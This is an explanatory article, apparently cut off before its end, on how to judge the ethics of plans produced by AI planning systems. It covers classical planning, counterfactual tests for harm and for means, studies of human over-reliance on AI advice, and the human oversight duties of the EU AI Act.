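# Judging the ethics of plans made by AI planning systems

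## What does an AI planner produce, and what does it leave out?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given starting situation to a goal. The sequence it returns is called a plan. Planners are used in robotics, game playing and other fields. Researchers have mostly judged a plan by whether it reaches the goal and what resources it requires. A small number of researchers now also ask whether a plan is ethically acceptable, and try to state that question precisely enough for a program to answer it.

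Most of this work builds on classical planning, the simplest form of the problem. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) traces the framework to STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes it as a single agent acting in a world it can observe completely, where every action has one certain result. Hospitals and roads do not meet those conditions, but assuming them makes it possible to define a plan exactly.

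### What goes into a planning model

In an invented example, a hospital robot has to bring medicine at night from the pharmacy to a patient in a single room. It can cut through a ward, which wakes the patients there, or take a long corridor around it.

Before a planner can work on this problem, somebody has to write a planning model, a formal description of the facts, the actions, the starting state and the goal. This model has three variables. The robot's position has seven possible values (the pharmacy, the ward, four stretches of corridor and the patient's room). The medicine is on the shelf, on the robot or delivered. The ward patients are asleep or awake. A fact is one variable having one value, such as "medicine = delivered", and a state is a complete set of facts describing the world at one moment. There are 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 possible states.

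Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. To hand over the medicine, the robot must be in the patient's room with the medicine on board, and the effect is "medicine = delivered". To enter the ward, the robot must be next door, and the effects are that the robot is in the ward and the patients are awake. An action changes only what its effects mention. In the starting state, the robot is in the pharmacy, the medicine is on the shelf and the patients are asleep. The goal is the single fact "medicine = delivered", and any state containing that fact counts as a goal state, whatever else is true in it. Every action has a cost of 1.

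*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search* gives a general definition of a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, S_G, A, f⟩, where S is the set of all states, s₀ is the starting state, S_G is the set of goal states, A(s) is the set of actions possible in state s, and f(a, s) is the state that results from performing action a in s. The only requirements for a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₘ to be a plan are that each action is possible in the state where it is performed and that the last state belongs to S_G.

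Since 1998, the standard language for describing problems to planners has been PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description usually comes in two files. The domain file defines the actions and the kinds of relation that can hold between things, which many problems can share. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In a logistics example from Corrêa and colleagues, the expression "(at car1 city2)" means that a certain car is in a certain city. For the robot, the domain file would define moving, picking up and handing over, and the task file would describe this hospital tonight. A general-purpose planner can take any such pair of files, so the same program can route parcels or solve a Rubik's Cube. Its only information about hospitals is what the two files contain.

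### How search finds a plan

From the starting state, the robot can pick up the medicine, enter the ward empty-handed, or set off down the corridor empty-handed. The planner computes the state each action would produce, picks one of those states, computes the states that could follow it, and repeats this until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. The plan is the sequence of actions that leads to that state.

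A program could search all 42 states, but this quickly becomes impractical for larger problems because each new two-valued variable doubles the number of states, and thirty such variables give more than a billion. Most planners therefore use a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a given state is from the goal. Once the robot has picked up the medicine, a good heuristic gives an estimate of two steps from the ward (enter the room, hand over the medicine) and four from the first stretch of corridor, because turning back and crossing the ward would be quicker than going on.

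Search methods use the estimate differently. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state that looks closest to the goal. A* adds the cost of reaching each state to the estimated cost of getting from there to the goal, and continues from the state with the lowest total. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first plan A* returns is guaranteed to have the lowest possible cost. Greedy search lacks this guarantee but is often much faster.

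How many tasks a planner solves depends heavily on its heuristic. Corrêa and colleagues ran greedy search on 720 test tasks, using the same simple planner and changing only the heuristic. The planner solved 120 tasks with no guidance, 243 with a widely used general-purpose heuristic, and 373 with heuristics that the language model DeepSeek R1 had written for each type of problem. All of these heuristics estimated only the distance to the goal.

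### Satisficing and optimal plans

A satisficing plan is any plan that reaches the goal, at any cost. An optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest cost, as defined in the model. A plan's cost is usually the sum of its actions' costs (*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, 2026). Usage varies a little. *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025) reserves "satisficing setting" for programs that still try to shorten their plans, and uses "agile" for those that ignore plan quality.

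The International Planning Competition, held every two or three years since 1998, shows what the field rewards. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring for the classical track. In the optimal division, a planner earned 1 point for each task it solved at the lowest possible cost and 0 otherwise. In the satisficing division, it earned C*/C, where C is the cost of its lowest-cost plan and C* is the cost of a reference plan, usually an optimal one. In the agile division, the score depended only on speed, with full marks for a solution within one second and none at 300 seconds. These measures suit the competition's purpose, which is to compare search techniques. The tasks included a board-game maze and the layout of quantum circuits, where a plan would not disturb anyone.

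The hospital is different. The two routes compare as follows, with the last row applying the competition's satisficing formula to the invented case.

| | Through the ward | By the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, and so cost | 4 | 7 |
| Medicine delivered | yes | yes |
| Ward patients at the end | awake | asleep |
| Optimal planner | always returns this plan | never returns it |
| Satisficing planner | may return it | may return it |
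| Score (C*/C) | 1 | 4/7, about 0.57 |

An optimal planner always returns the ward route, because its cost of 4 is the lowest of any plan: pick up the medicine, enter the ward, enter the room, and hand over the medicine. A satisficing planner may return either route, and could send the robot up and down the corridor a few times first. Which plan it returns depends on the heuristic and on details such as the order in which the program stores its actions, so if it returns the corridor plan, the patients stay asleep by luck.

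The model does represent whether the patients are asleep. Entering the ward wakes them, so a planner that returns the ward route has also computed a final state in which they are awake. But neither the goal nor the costs refer to that fact, so an optimal planner would return the same plan if the modeller had left the variable out. If a shortcut reduced the more considerate corridor route to 4 steps, it would only tie with the ward route, and an optimal planner could still return either.

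The modeller could repair the problem in two ways, but each has drawbacks. One is to add "patients = asleep" to the goal, so that both kinds of planner must use the corridor. But if the corridor is blocked, the problem then has no solution and the medicine isn't delivered, however urgently the patient needs it. The other is to raise the cost of entering the ward. The other three actions on that route cost 3 in total, so the corridor becomes the lower-cost route once entering the ward costs more than 4. Someone then has to decide how many steps of walking a ward's sleep is worth, and that judgement is hidden in a number that also stands for time or battery charge. Standard conventions make this repair more awkward. For example, the International Planning Competition specified for its 2026 numeric tracks that an action's cost may not depend on the state. Under that rule, entering the ward would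 cost the same at noon as at midnight unless the modeller wrote two separate actions for it.

Either repair can work for a harm the modeller has foreseen, and that may be enough for some applications, but neither gives a general way to find what is wrong with a finished plan.

Newer planning programs do not change this. Large language models can write plans too, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created tasks, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. A language model's training text covers hospitals and sleeping patients, so the model might avoid the ward without being told to. But a task counted as solved if a validation tool confirmed the plan, and such a tool would accept either route.

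### Machine ethics

Machine ethics studies how machines could take moral considerations into account when they act. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2006) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which he later described for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and determine what should be done in them. Moor puts the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories in this group because their makers designed them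 to consult three laws before acting. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, like a normal adult human.

The hospital robot as first modelled is an ethical impact agent. Closing the ward to it at night makes it an implicit one. A planner with an ethical check is an explicit agent, because it contains a moral valuation (numbers rating how good or bad actions and facts are) and applies a general principle to any plan. It is a limited example, because people supply both the numbers and the principle, and because it checks plans against only one principle, whereas Moor expected explicit agents to find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. However, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree, and counted a computer that serves as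 an ethical adviser as part of the subject.

Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. That may well be right, but it matters little here because a program can test a plan against a principle whether or not it counts as an agent.

Four principles from moral philosophy recur in the work on planning. Utilitarianism requires an agent to do whatever leads to the best overall outcome. Deontology, in the narrow sense planning researchers use, permits any act that is good or neutral in itself, regardless of its results. Harm avoidance forbids causing harm, even for a greater good. The principle of double effect permits a harmful side effect if the act is not bad in itself, the agent intends only good, the harm is not a means to the goal, and the good outweighs the harm.

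Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel, computer scientists at the University of Freiburg, applied these principles to whole plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, a 2018 workshop paper. They presented a revised version under the same title at a conference in 2019, followed by a journal article that Lindner's publication list dates to 2020. They argue that planning research has mainly focused on generating satisficing or optimal plans, which is not enough when planners make decisions that are relevant to humans. In their view, the ethical consequences of such plans must also be evaluated, which requires extending existing principles from single actions to whole plans.

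## Why do the ethics of a plan matter if a person makes the decision?

When a robot carries out its own plan, nobody stands between the plan and its effects, so the case for checking the plan first is easy to make. Lindner and colleagues had such machines in mind, and their paper opens with vehicles that drive themselves and robots that help around the house. But many planning systems only give advice. A nurse, an army officer or a traveller reads the plan and decides whether to follow it, and it is less obvious why a program should judge the plan's ethics as well. Lindner and colleagues do not argue this case separately. The argument for it needs four premises:

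1. A planner takes account only of what its planning model values.
2. It reduces a very large number of possible plans to one or a few, and the person sees only those.
3. People tend to accept what a machine recommends, even when the recommendation is wrong.
4. Harm that builds up over a long plan is hard to see by reading the plan.

If all four claims hold, a harmful plan can reach someone who sees no better option, is inclined to approve it and cannot easily see the harm. That person's approval is weak evidence that the plan is acceptable, so the plan needs a separate ethical evaluation. The claims about planners follow largely from how planners work, but the claims about people need experimental evidence, which supports them only partly.

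### What the model values

The hospital robot wakes a ward because neither its goal nor its costs include sleep, which is a simple case of premise 1. An engineer could reply that this is a fault in the model, that ethics belongs in the goal and the costs, and that no separate check is needed once the modeller adds the missing values.

For some ethical principles, the engineer is right. The deontological principle rules out only plans that contain a bad action, so a modeller can get the same result by deleting bad actions from the model. Lindner and colleagues define the utilitarian principle so that a plan is permitted only if the total value of the facts in its final state is at least as high as in any other reachable state. They point out that this closely resembles over-subscription planning, in which a planner that cannot meet all its goals looks for the most valuable set it can achieve.

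Other principles depend on how a harm comes about, which a total cannot capture. Lindner and colleagues show this with two well-known thought experiments. In the lever case, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the tram's path. In the model, the five are worth 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one man is worth 1 or −1. In both cases, acting gives a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives one worth 1 − 5 = −4.

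A planner that maximises the total therefore treats the lever and footbridge cases alike. A rule against using harm as a means to the goal distinguishes them. To apply this rule, a program reruns the plan with the man's death removed from the effects. In the lever case, the five people still survive because the tram has already left their track. In the footbridge case, the tram kills them, so the man's death was the means of saving them and the rule forbids the plan.

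The modeller could also rule out pushing by giving it a prohibitive penalty, and Lindner and colleagues mark pushing as bad in itself. But like the repairs to the hospital model, this works only for a harm someone has foreseen. The rerun can find the same problem in a combination of actions that nobody had examined.

A separate check can also test a plan from any source. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed as a wrapper around an existing planner, so that users can keep the planner and model they already trust.

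However, the check uses the same model as the planner, plus moral values that somebody has to supply. If that person gives the patients' sleep a value of zero, the check will approve the route through the ward. Premise 1 is therefore a strong reason to put moral values into the model, but a weaker reason to run a separate check, because the check cannot find a harm the modeller left out.

### One plan out of many

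A recommendation can leave out many alternatives, as hospital scheduling shows. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies the resource nurse on a labour ward, who decides which nurse cares for each patient and which room each patient goes to. A labour nurse can usually care for at most two patients at once. Within that limit, there are 1,440 ways to assign six patients to four nurses, not counting the choice of rooms.

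Gombolay and colleagues built a program that learned from expert demonstrations how to make these choices. It is a trained scheduler, not a classical planner, but its output reaches the decision-maker in much the same way. In their experiment, a small robot or a computer read out a recommendation that was also shown on screen, and the participant clicked a button to accept or reject it. The team then ran a pilot on a real labour ward, where the robot used computer vision to read the ward's current state, suggested how to allocate resources, and used speech recognition to process the resource nurse's response.

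Armed forces are developing similar tools. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that military decision-support systems can now help to generate courses of action, route forces and allocate supplies. A human expert can accept or reject their suggestions. Most of these systems are still in research and development, but some are in use. One American example, the Maven Smart System, mainly helps to identify targets, which is not planning in the sense used here, but it shows how much such tools can reduce the number of people involved in a decision. According to Kahn and colleagues, an army unit of twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff.

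Ordinary users also see plans, because many assistants built on large language models now show a plan before they act on it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as increasingly common. Some of these assistants let the user rewrite the plan, which gives more control than only accepting or rejecting it.

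A resource nurse working alone also narrows the options, considering only a few of the 1,440 assignments and probably fewer than a program does. But an experienced nurse can rule out an option for reasons nobody has written down, such as an old quarrel between a patient and a staff member, whereas a program rules out options based on what it has learned or what its model contains. Premise 2 is therefore true of almost any planner, but it matters morally only where the model has left out something important.

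How much the plan's ethics matter also depends on what the person can do next. After rejecting one assignment, the nurse still doesn't know which of the other 1,439 would be better. The system by Krarup and colleagues partly solves this by letting the user suggest a change, such as replacing one action with another. The planner then produces a new plan that follows the suggestion, and the user can compare the two. This helps only if the user thinks of the better alternative.

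### How often people accept a bad plan

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Most experiments on reliance use single judgements, such as a label or a diagnosis. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most relevant study here because it tested whole plans.

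In one study, 248 people recruited online used an assistant built on a large language model for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. 121 participants could edit the plan first, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. In a separate split, 124 of the 248 could correct individual actions while the assistant was working. The plans for the three higher-risk tasks contained flaws, and those for the three lower-risk tasks were sound.

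The table gives the results for the plans. Quality is scored out of 5, and the ranges cover the different participant groups. The calibrated trust score is high when people trust a sound plan or distrust a flawed one.

| Task | Quality of the original plan | Average quality after editing | Calibrated trust in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0.11–0.27 |
| 2 (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 |
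| 3 (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 0.03–0.10 |
| 4 (sound) | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 0.80–0.97 |
| 5 (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 0.82–0.90 |
| 6 (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 0.75–0.85 |

Most people trusted most plans, good or bad. The average score across all six tasks was 0.50, the same as someone would get by trusting every plan without reading it. Being able to edit the plan did not raise the score.

This happened even though 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan. As a group, they deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. Editing sometimes helped. In task 1, the assistant had put two actions into a single step and then missed one of the transactions. Nobody who had to use that plan unchanged got a correct result, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit it. But people often did not know where to intervene, and editing made all three sound plans worse on average.

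Correcting the assistant while it worked was more useful in one case, task 6. The plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. When people could step in, correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, though more than three quarters of people still got a wrong result.

The study is limited evidence for premise 3. All the flawed plans belonged to the higher-risk tasks, so the effect of the flaws is hard to separate from the effect of the stakes. The flaws were also practical rather than ethical, and a person who overlooks a missing payment might still object to a plan that hurts somebody.

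Training and expertise seem to help people resist wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, which they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong advice from the algorithm, compared with 18.2% for the public.

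The comparison is imperfect. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets also did better in practice rounds, although the estimate adjusts for this. The task was a single identification, which is far simpler than reviewing a plan.

Both groups erred much more often by rejecting correct advice, which they did in about 45% of trials, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. Kahn and colleagues caution that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer. But rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. They give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its output.

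Over-reliance was far higher in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI system suggested a wrong label, 66% of the tutors' answers and 75.5% of the online group's answers were wrong. Some of these people would have made the same mistake unaided, but a control group that saw no suggestions gave significantly fewer wrong answers on the same questions.

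Gombolay and colleagues asked 24 nurses and doctors to run a simulated labour ward for four ten-minute sessions, with good advice in some and bad advice in others. The staff accepted 90% of the good recommendations. Robohub's *MIT robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor* reports that they also rejected deliberately bad advice. The staff were doing a familiar job and could compare each suggestion with what they would have done themselves. Gombolay and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), in which a robot guided people through a mock building fire. Every participant followed the robot, even when it led them along unsafe routes or appeared to malfunction.

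Premise 3 therefore holds only in a moderate form. People reject some of a machine's recommendations, but they accept enough bad advice to matter. How much bad advice they accept depends on their expertise and on whether they can check the answer.

The person deciding whether to use a plan is a real moral safeguard, and in one respect a better one than any program, because people can notice harms that the model leaves out. A nurse knows that patients need sleep even if the model has no variable for it. But many of the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had the authority to refuse a plan without being able to see what was wrong with it. An automated ethical check would be most useful for harms that the model includes but a reader is likely to miss.

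### Harm that is hard to see in the plan

Even when a plan has only one step, its harm may not be visible in the plan. In the lever case, the plan is "pull the lever", and the only effect listed for that action is that the lever changes position. The man dies two time steps later, after the tram has moved. The tram's movement is an exogenous event, a change that happens at a set time without the agent causing it, so it does not appear in the plan. A person reading the plan has to work out how the action and the event combine, but a program can simulate both and check whether the man is dead in the final state.

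The difficulty grows with the length of the plan. To test whether a plan causes harm, Lindner and colleagues ask whether the harm would still occur if the agent skipped any combination of the plan's actions. A plan of 20 actions has 1,048,576 combinations. Nobody can check them all by hand, and doing so may be hard even for a program.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether people review AI plans better when prompted to think harder. In their study, 214 people reviewed plans for five writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts. The researchers planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group had no prompt.

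The "what if" question is a rough counterfactual test that readers do in their heads. People who answered it accepted flawed work most often, and people who looked for assumptions accepted it least often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Although the paper's abstract recommends the assumptions prompt, people who used it had lower odds of judging the work accurately than people with no prompt, after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. The study therefore does not show that either prompt helps people review a plan.

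Premise 4 is plausible, but it has the least direct evidence. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared short plans with long ones while keeping everything else the same, and neither study planted a moral fault. The argument from simulation and counting shows that some harms are hard to work out, but not how often they occur in the plans that people actually receive.

### What Article 14 requires

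European law relies heavily on people to oversee AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The provider must make it possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, for the people in charge of oversight to:

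- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act singles out automation bias as a particular concern for systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, which describes an advisory planner well. But Article 14 requires only that people be able to remain aware of this bias. It doesn't limit how often they may accept bad advice or require anyone to measure this. It also doesn't require an ethical evaluation of each plan. A provider could use such an evaluation to help people interpret a plan, but passing it would not prove that the oversight is effective.

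These duties do not apply yet because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These systems are for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery.

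The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. It adds that a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although special rules apply to systems for public authorities. A planner that a private hospital installs in early 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

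Only some planners that affect people count as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. The status of a program that assigns nurses to patients is less clear, and may depend on whether it allocates work according to the nurses' individual behaviour or traits. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 would not protect people affected by an army's courses of action. Kahn and colleagues point instead to a political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, which urges states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias.

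### False confidence and shared responsibility

An ethical check is also an automated recommendation, so premise 3 applies to it. Someone who would have read a plan carefully may not do so if a program has marked it permissible. This objection is serious, and the evidence on reliance gives it some support.

Kahn and colleagues told some participants that the source of the advice had "undergone extensive testing and training" and told others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after the first description and 4.6% after the second, while the public responded almost identically to both. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory it often would be, but in the experiment the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so advice with the first description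 was no more accurate.

In three small studies in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), with 80 participants in total, people over-relied on the AI system more when they reported more trust in it, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78. Under-reliance fell as trust rose. If a mark of approval raises trust, it may lead people to accept more good plans and more bad ones. This is an inference, because the studies measured trust in the system's answers and included no moral verdicts.

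An ethical check could also fail by giving no warning. If the model omits a harm, the check will not flag it, and the user may conclude that no harm exists. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from following wrong advice, which was the only kind their experiment could test. For an ethical check, missing warnings may be the greater danger. A reliable check could even make matters worse, since a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

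Part of the answer is for the program to give a narrower verdict. No program can establish that a plan is ethical, but it can report that "this plan passes the do-no-harm test, given the following values." That wording shows the user what the program tested, leaves room for a harm outside the list, and makes clear that a different principle might forbid the same plan. However, busy people may not read the longer version.

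The objection also concerns responsibility. If a harmful plan passes the check and a nurse approves it, the nurse can blame the check, the developer can blame the nurse, and both can blame the person who wrote the model. The planner cannot be held responsible, so responsibility has to rest with people, who control different parts of the decision.

The modeller decides which facts the model contains, and either sets the moral values or takes them from someone else. Lindner and colleagues also leave the modeller to decide whether an action with bad effects must itself count as bad. Their consequence-based principles judge only the final state of a plan, so the modeller must add a fact to record any harm that occurs midway and is gone by the end. If the modeller forgets, the check will miss the harm, and a user could not tell this from the verdict.

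The organisation that uses the planner controls the conditions in which people review plans. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary competence. Kahn and colleagues write that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are attributable to the organisation's leaders, not to the individual operator's bias. The same would apply to a hospital that gave its nurses ten seconds to approve each plan.

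The user remains responsible for what a competent person could have noticed in the time available, especially facts about the situation that are missing from the model. In the system by Krarup and colleagues, the user also chooses the ethical principle, and so is partly responsible for the verdict.

An ethical check can keep these roles distinct if it records the principle, the values and the names of the people who chose them. An investigator can then trace a bad decision more easily than if the same judgements were hidden in the planner's action costs. But an approval without this record would give everyone involved an excuse to avoid responsibility.

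None of the experiments described here measured how an ethically checked plan changes a person's decision. Krarup and colleagues left user studies of their system to future work. A direct test would show the same plans to three groups: one would see no ethical verdicts, one would see correct verdicts, and one would see verdicts that miss some harms. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether people stop looking for harm once a program has approved the plan.

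## Why is it not enough to judge each action on its own?

The simplest ethical check is to judge each action in a plan separately and reject the plan if any action is bad. This is all the deontological principle requires. Most other principles depend on consequences, and an action's consequences depend on what comes before and after it. Harmless actions can therefore combine to do harm, and a plan can turn out well even though one of its steps makes things worse.

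### Where judging single actions goes wrong

Suppose a hospital lift works but keeps stopping between floors, and a maintenance robot has to switch it off to repair it. The model values a faulty lift at 1, a lift out of service at −2 and a repaired lift at 5. A utilitarian check of switching the lift off compares −2 with the 1 for leaving it alone and forbids the action, so the repair never happens. A check of the whole plan compares 5 with 1 and allows the plan. Lindner and colleagues use an early loss of this kind to explain why a program should judge plans as wholes.

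A single-action check can give the right answer if the program values switching the lift off by the best result it can lead to. But to find that result, the program has to examine the sequences of actions that could follow, so it is evaluating plans.

Harm can also come late, through an exogenous event, as when the tram kills the man some time after the bystander pulls the lever. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) notes that checking a single action for immediate bad consequences is trivial, and that whole plans are hard to check partly because consequences can be delayed. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel handle this by adding empty actions, which do nothing, to the end of a short plan until the time of the last scheduled event has passed. The program then judges the plan "pull the lever" by the state of the world after the tram has passed.

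Some harms result only from a combination of actions. Suppose a robot brings a patient two medicines that are safe alone but dangerous together. Judged from the starting state, neither delivery hurts anyone. A check that tracked the state as the plan unfolded would detect the harm, but it would attribute it entirely to the second delivery, whichever medicine that was, even though leaving out either delivery would have kept the patient safe.

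Finally, a plan can do harm and then repair it. For example, a robot might disconnect a patient's call button to clean it and reconnect it two minutes later. The patient can't call for help in the meantime, so a check of each action on its own rejects the disconnection, even though the plan does no harm if judged by its final state. Benninger concludes from such cases that a planner can't discard a half-finished plan just because it has caused harm so far, since a later action may undo the damage.

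### Rerunning the plan with actions left out

Harm in the final state is not enough to condemn a plan, because the harm may have been coming anyway. Lindner and colleagues therefore use a counterfactual test. For a single action, the question is whether the harm would still have happened without it. For a plan, the test works as follows:

1. Run the plan and list the bad facts in its final state.
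2. Choose any set of the plan's actions and replace each of them with the empty action.
3. Run the changed sequence from the same starting state. If the preconditions of an action do not hold when its turn comes, skip it and go on to the next.
4. Compare the two final states. If a bad fact on the list is now missing, the plan caused that harm.
5. Repeat with every other set of actions.

A plan passes only if every harm on the list survives every possible omission.

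The skipping rule in step 3 differs from ordinary planning, where one impossible action makes the whole sequence invalid. If the hospital robot never picks up the medicine, it cannot hand it over, so under the ordinary rule there would be no final state to compare. Under the skipping rule, the robot still makes the journey, but empty-handed. Actions that remain possible may also have different effects in the rerun, because some effects depend on conditions that the omission has changed.

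In the formula of Lindner and colleagues, skipping an action leaves the state unchanged. Read literally, this would also block any exogenous event due at that step, so the tram would stop for one step. Benninger instead replaces an impossible action with the empty action, so the robot does nothing and the tram keeps moving.

The hospital robot example shows why the test has to consider sets of actions. Suppose the robot must also return to the pharmacy, crossing the ward both ways. The plan has six actions: pick up the medicine, enter the ward, enter the patient's room, hand over the medicine, enter the ward again, and enter the pharmacy. At the end, the ward patients are awake.

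If the program leaves out only the first entry to the ward, the robot stays in the pharmacy. It skips the next two actions, which it can't perform from there, and then enters the ward when it should have been on its way back, waking the patients. If the program leaves out only the second entry, the first has already woken them. Removing either entry alone therefore makes no difference to whether the patients wake. If the program leaves out both, they stay asleep, so the plan caused the harm.

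Leaving out the entire plan would have given the same answer here, but this shortcut fails in a slightly more complex case. Suppose a lorry will arrive at dawn and wake the patients if the ward's window is open, and the robot begins by pressing a button in the pharmacy that closes the window. The patients now wake up if the robot does nothing or leaves out any single action. They sleep only if it closes the window and stays out of the ward. The plan has seven actions, so there are 128 possible sets of omissions.

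This example also shows how the test differs from a more familiar idea of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition. That account compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. The paper generalises this to a comparison with a chosen default action or policy. If the default is to do nothing, the robot has not harmed the patients, because the lorry would have woken them anyway. Under the test on plans, there is a harm, because one part of the robot's plan spoiled the quiet night that another part had made possible.

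Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel chose this stricter standard deliberately. Suppose a call button is disconnected at the start, and the robot connects it and later disconnects it again. The patient ends up no worse off, but the button would still work if the robot had skipped the last action, so the plan fails the standard. Under a rule that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994, a harm in the final state is acceptable if it was already there at the start. The stricter standard seems right if the robot disconnects the button for no reason, but harsh if the robot had only borrowed a cable that it needed elsewhere.

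The test can also miss something an agent plainly did. Suppose a robot drops and ruins a blood sample an hour before a power cut would have ruined it in the refrigerator. The sample is lost whichever actions the program leaves out, so the test finds that the plan caused no harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. An investigator who relied on the test would be wrong about what happened to the sample, even if one can argue that nobody ends up worse off.

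### When is a harm a means to the goal?

Some ethical principles allow harm as a side effect but forbid it as a means. Removing whole actions from a plan cannot distinguish the two, because the five people die if the bystander doesn't pull the lever in the lever case or push the man in the footbridge case. The test for means therefore keeps every action in the plan and deletes only the harmful fact from the actions' effects.

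Lindner and colleagues count a fact as a means to a goal if the original plan achieves the goal but no longer does so once the program deletes the fact from the effects of some set of actions. The fact may still come about in another way when the program reruns the plan, because the program deletes only those occurrences.

Lindner and colleagues illustrated the idea in their 2018 workshop version with a robot that can serve tea only to people who want it. The robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. If the program deletes "Bob wants tea" from the effects of the announcement, the robot skips serving Bob but still serves Alice. Bob's wish is therefore a means to Bob having tea, but not to Alice having it.

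An earlier definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) gets this wrong. Under it, a fact is a means to a result if the fact is a precondition of one action in the plan and the result is an effect of a later action. Bob's wish is a precondition of serving Bob, and Alice's tea is an effect of the next action, so Bob's wish counts as a means to Alice's tea because of the order of the actions, even though nothing connects the two facts.

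Deleting a fact is easy when it occurs only once. When several actions produce it, the program has to decide which occurrences to delete. Lindner and colleagues use two examples to show that neither obvious choice works.

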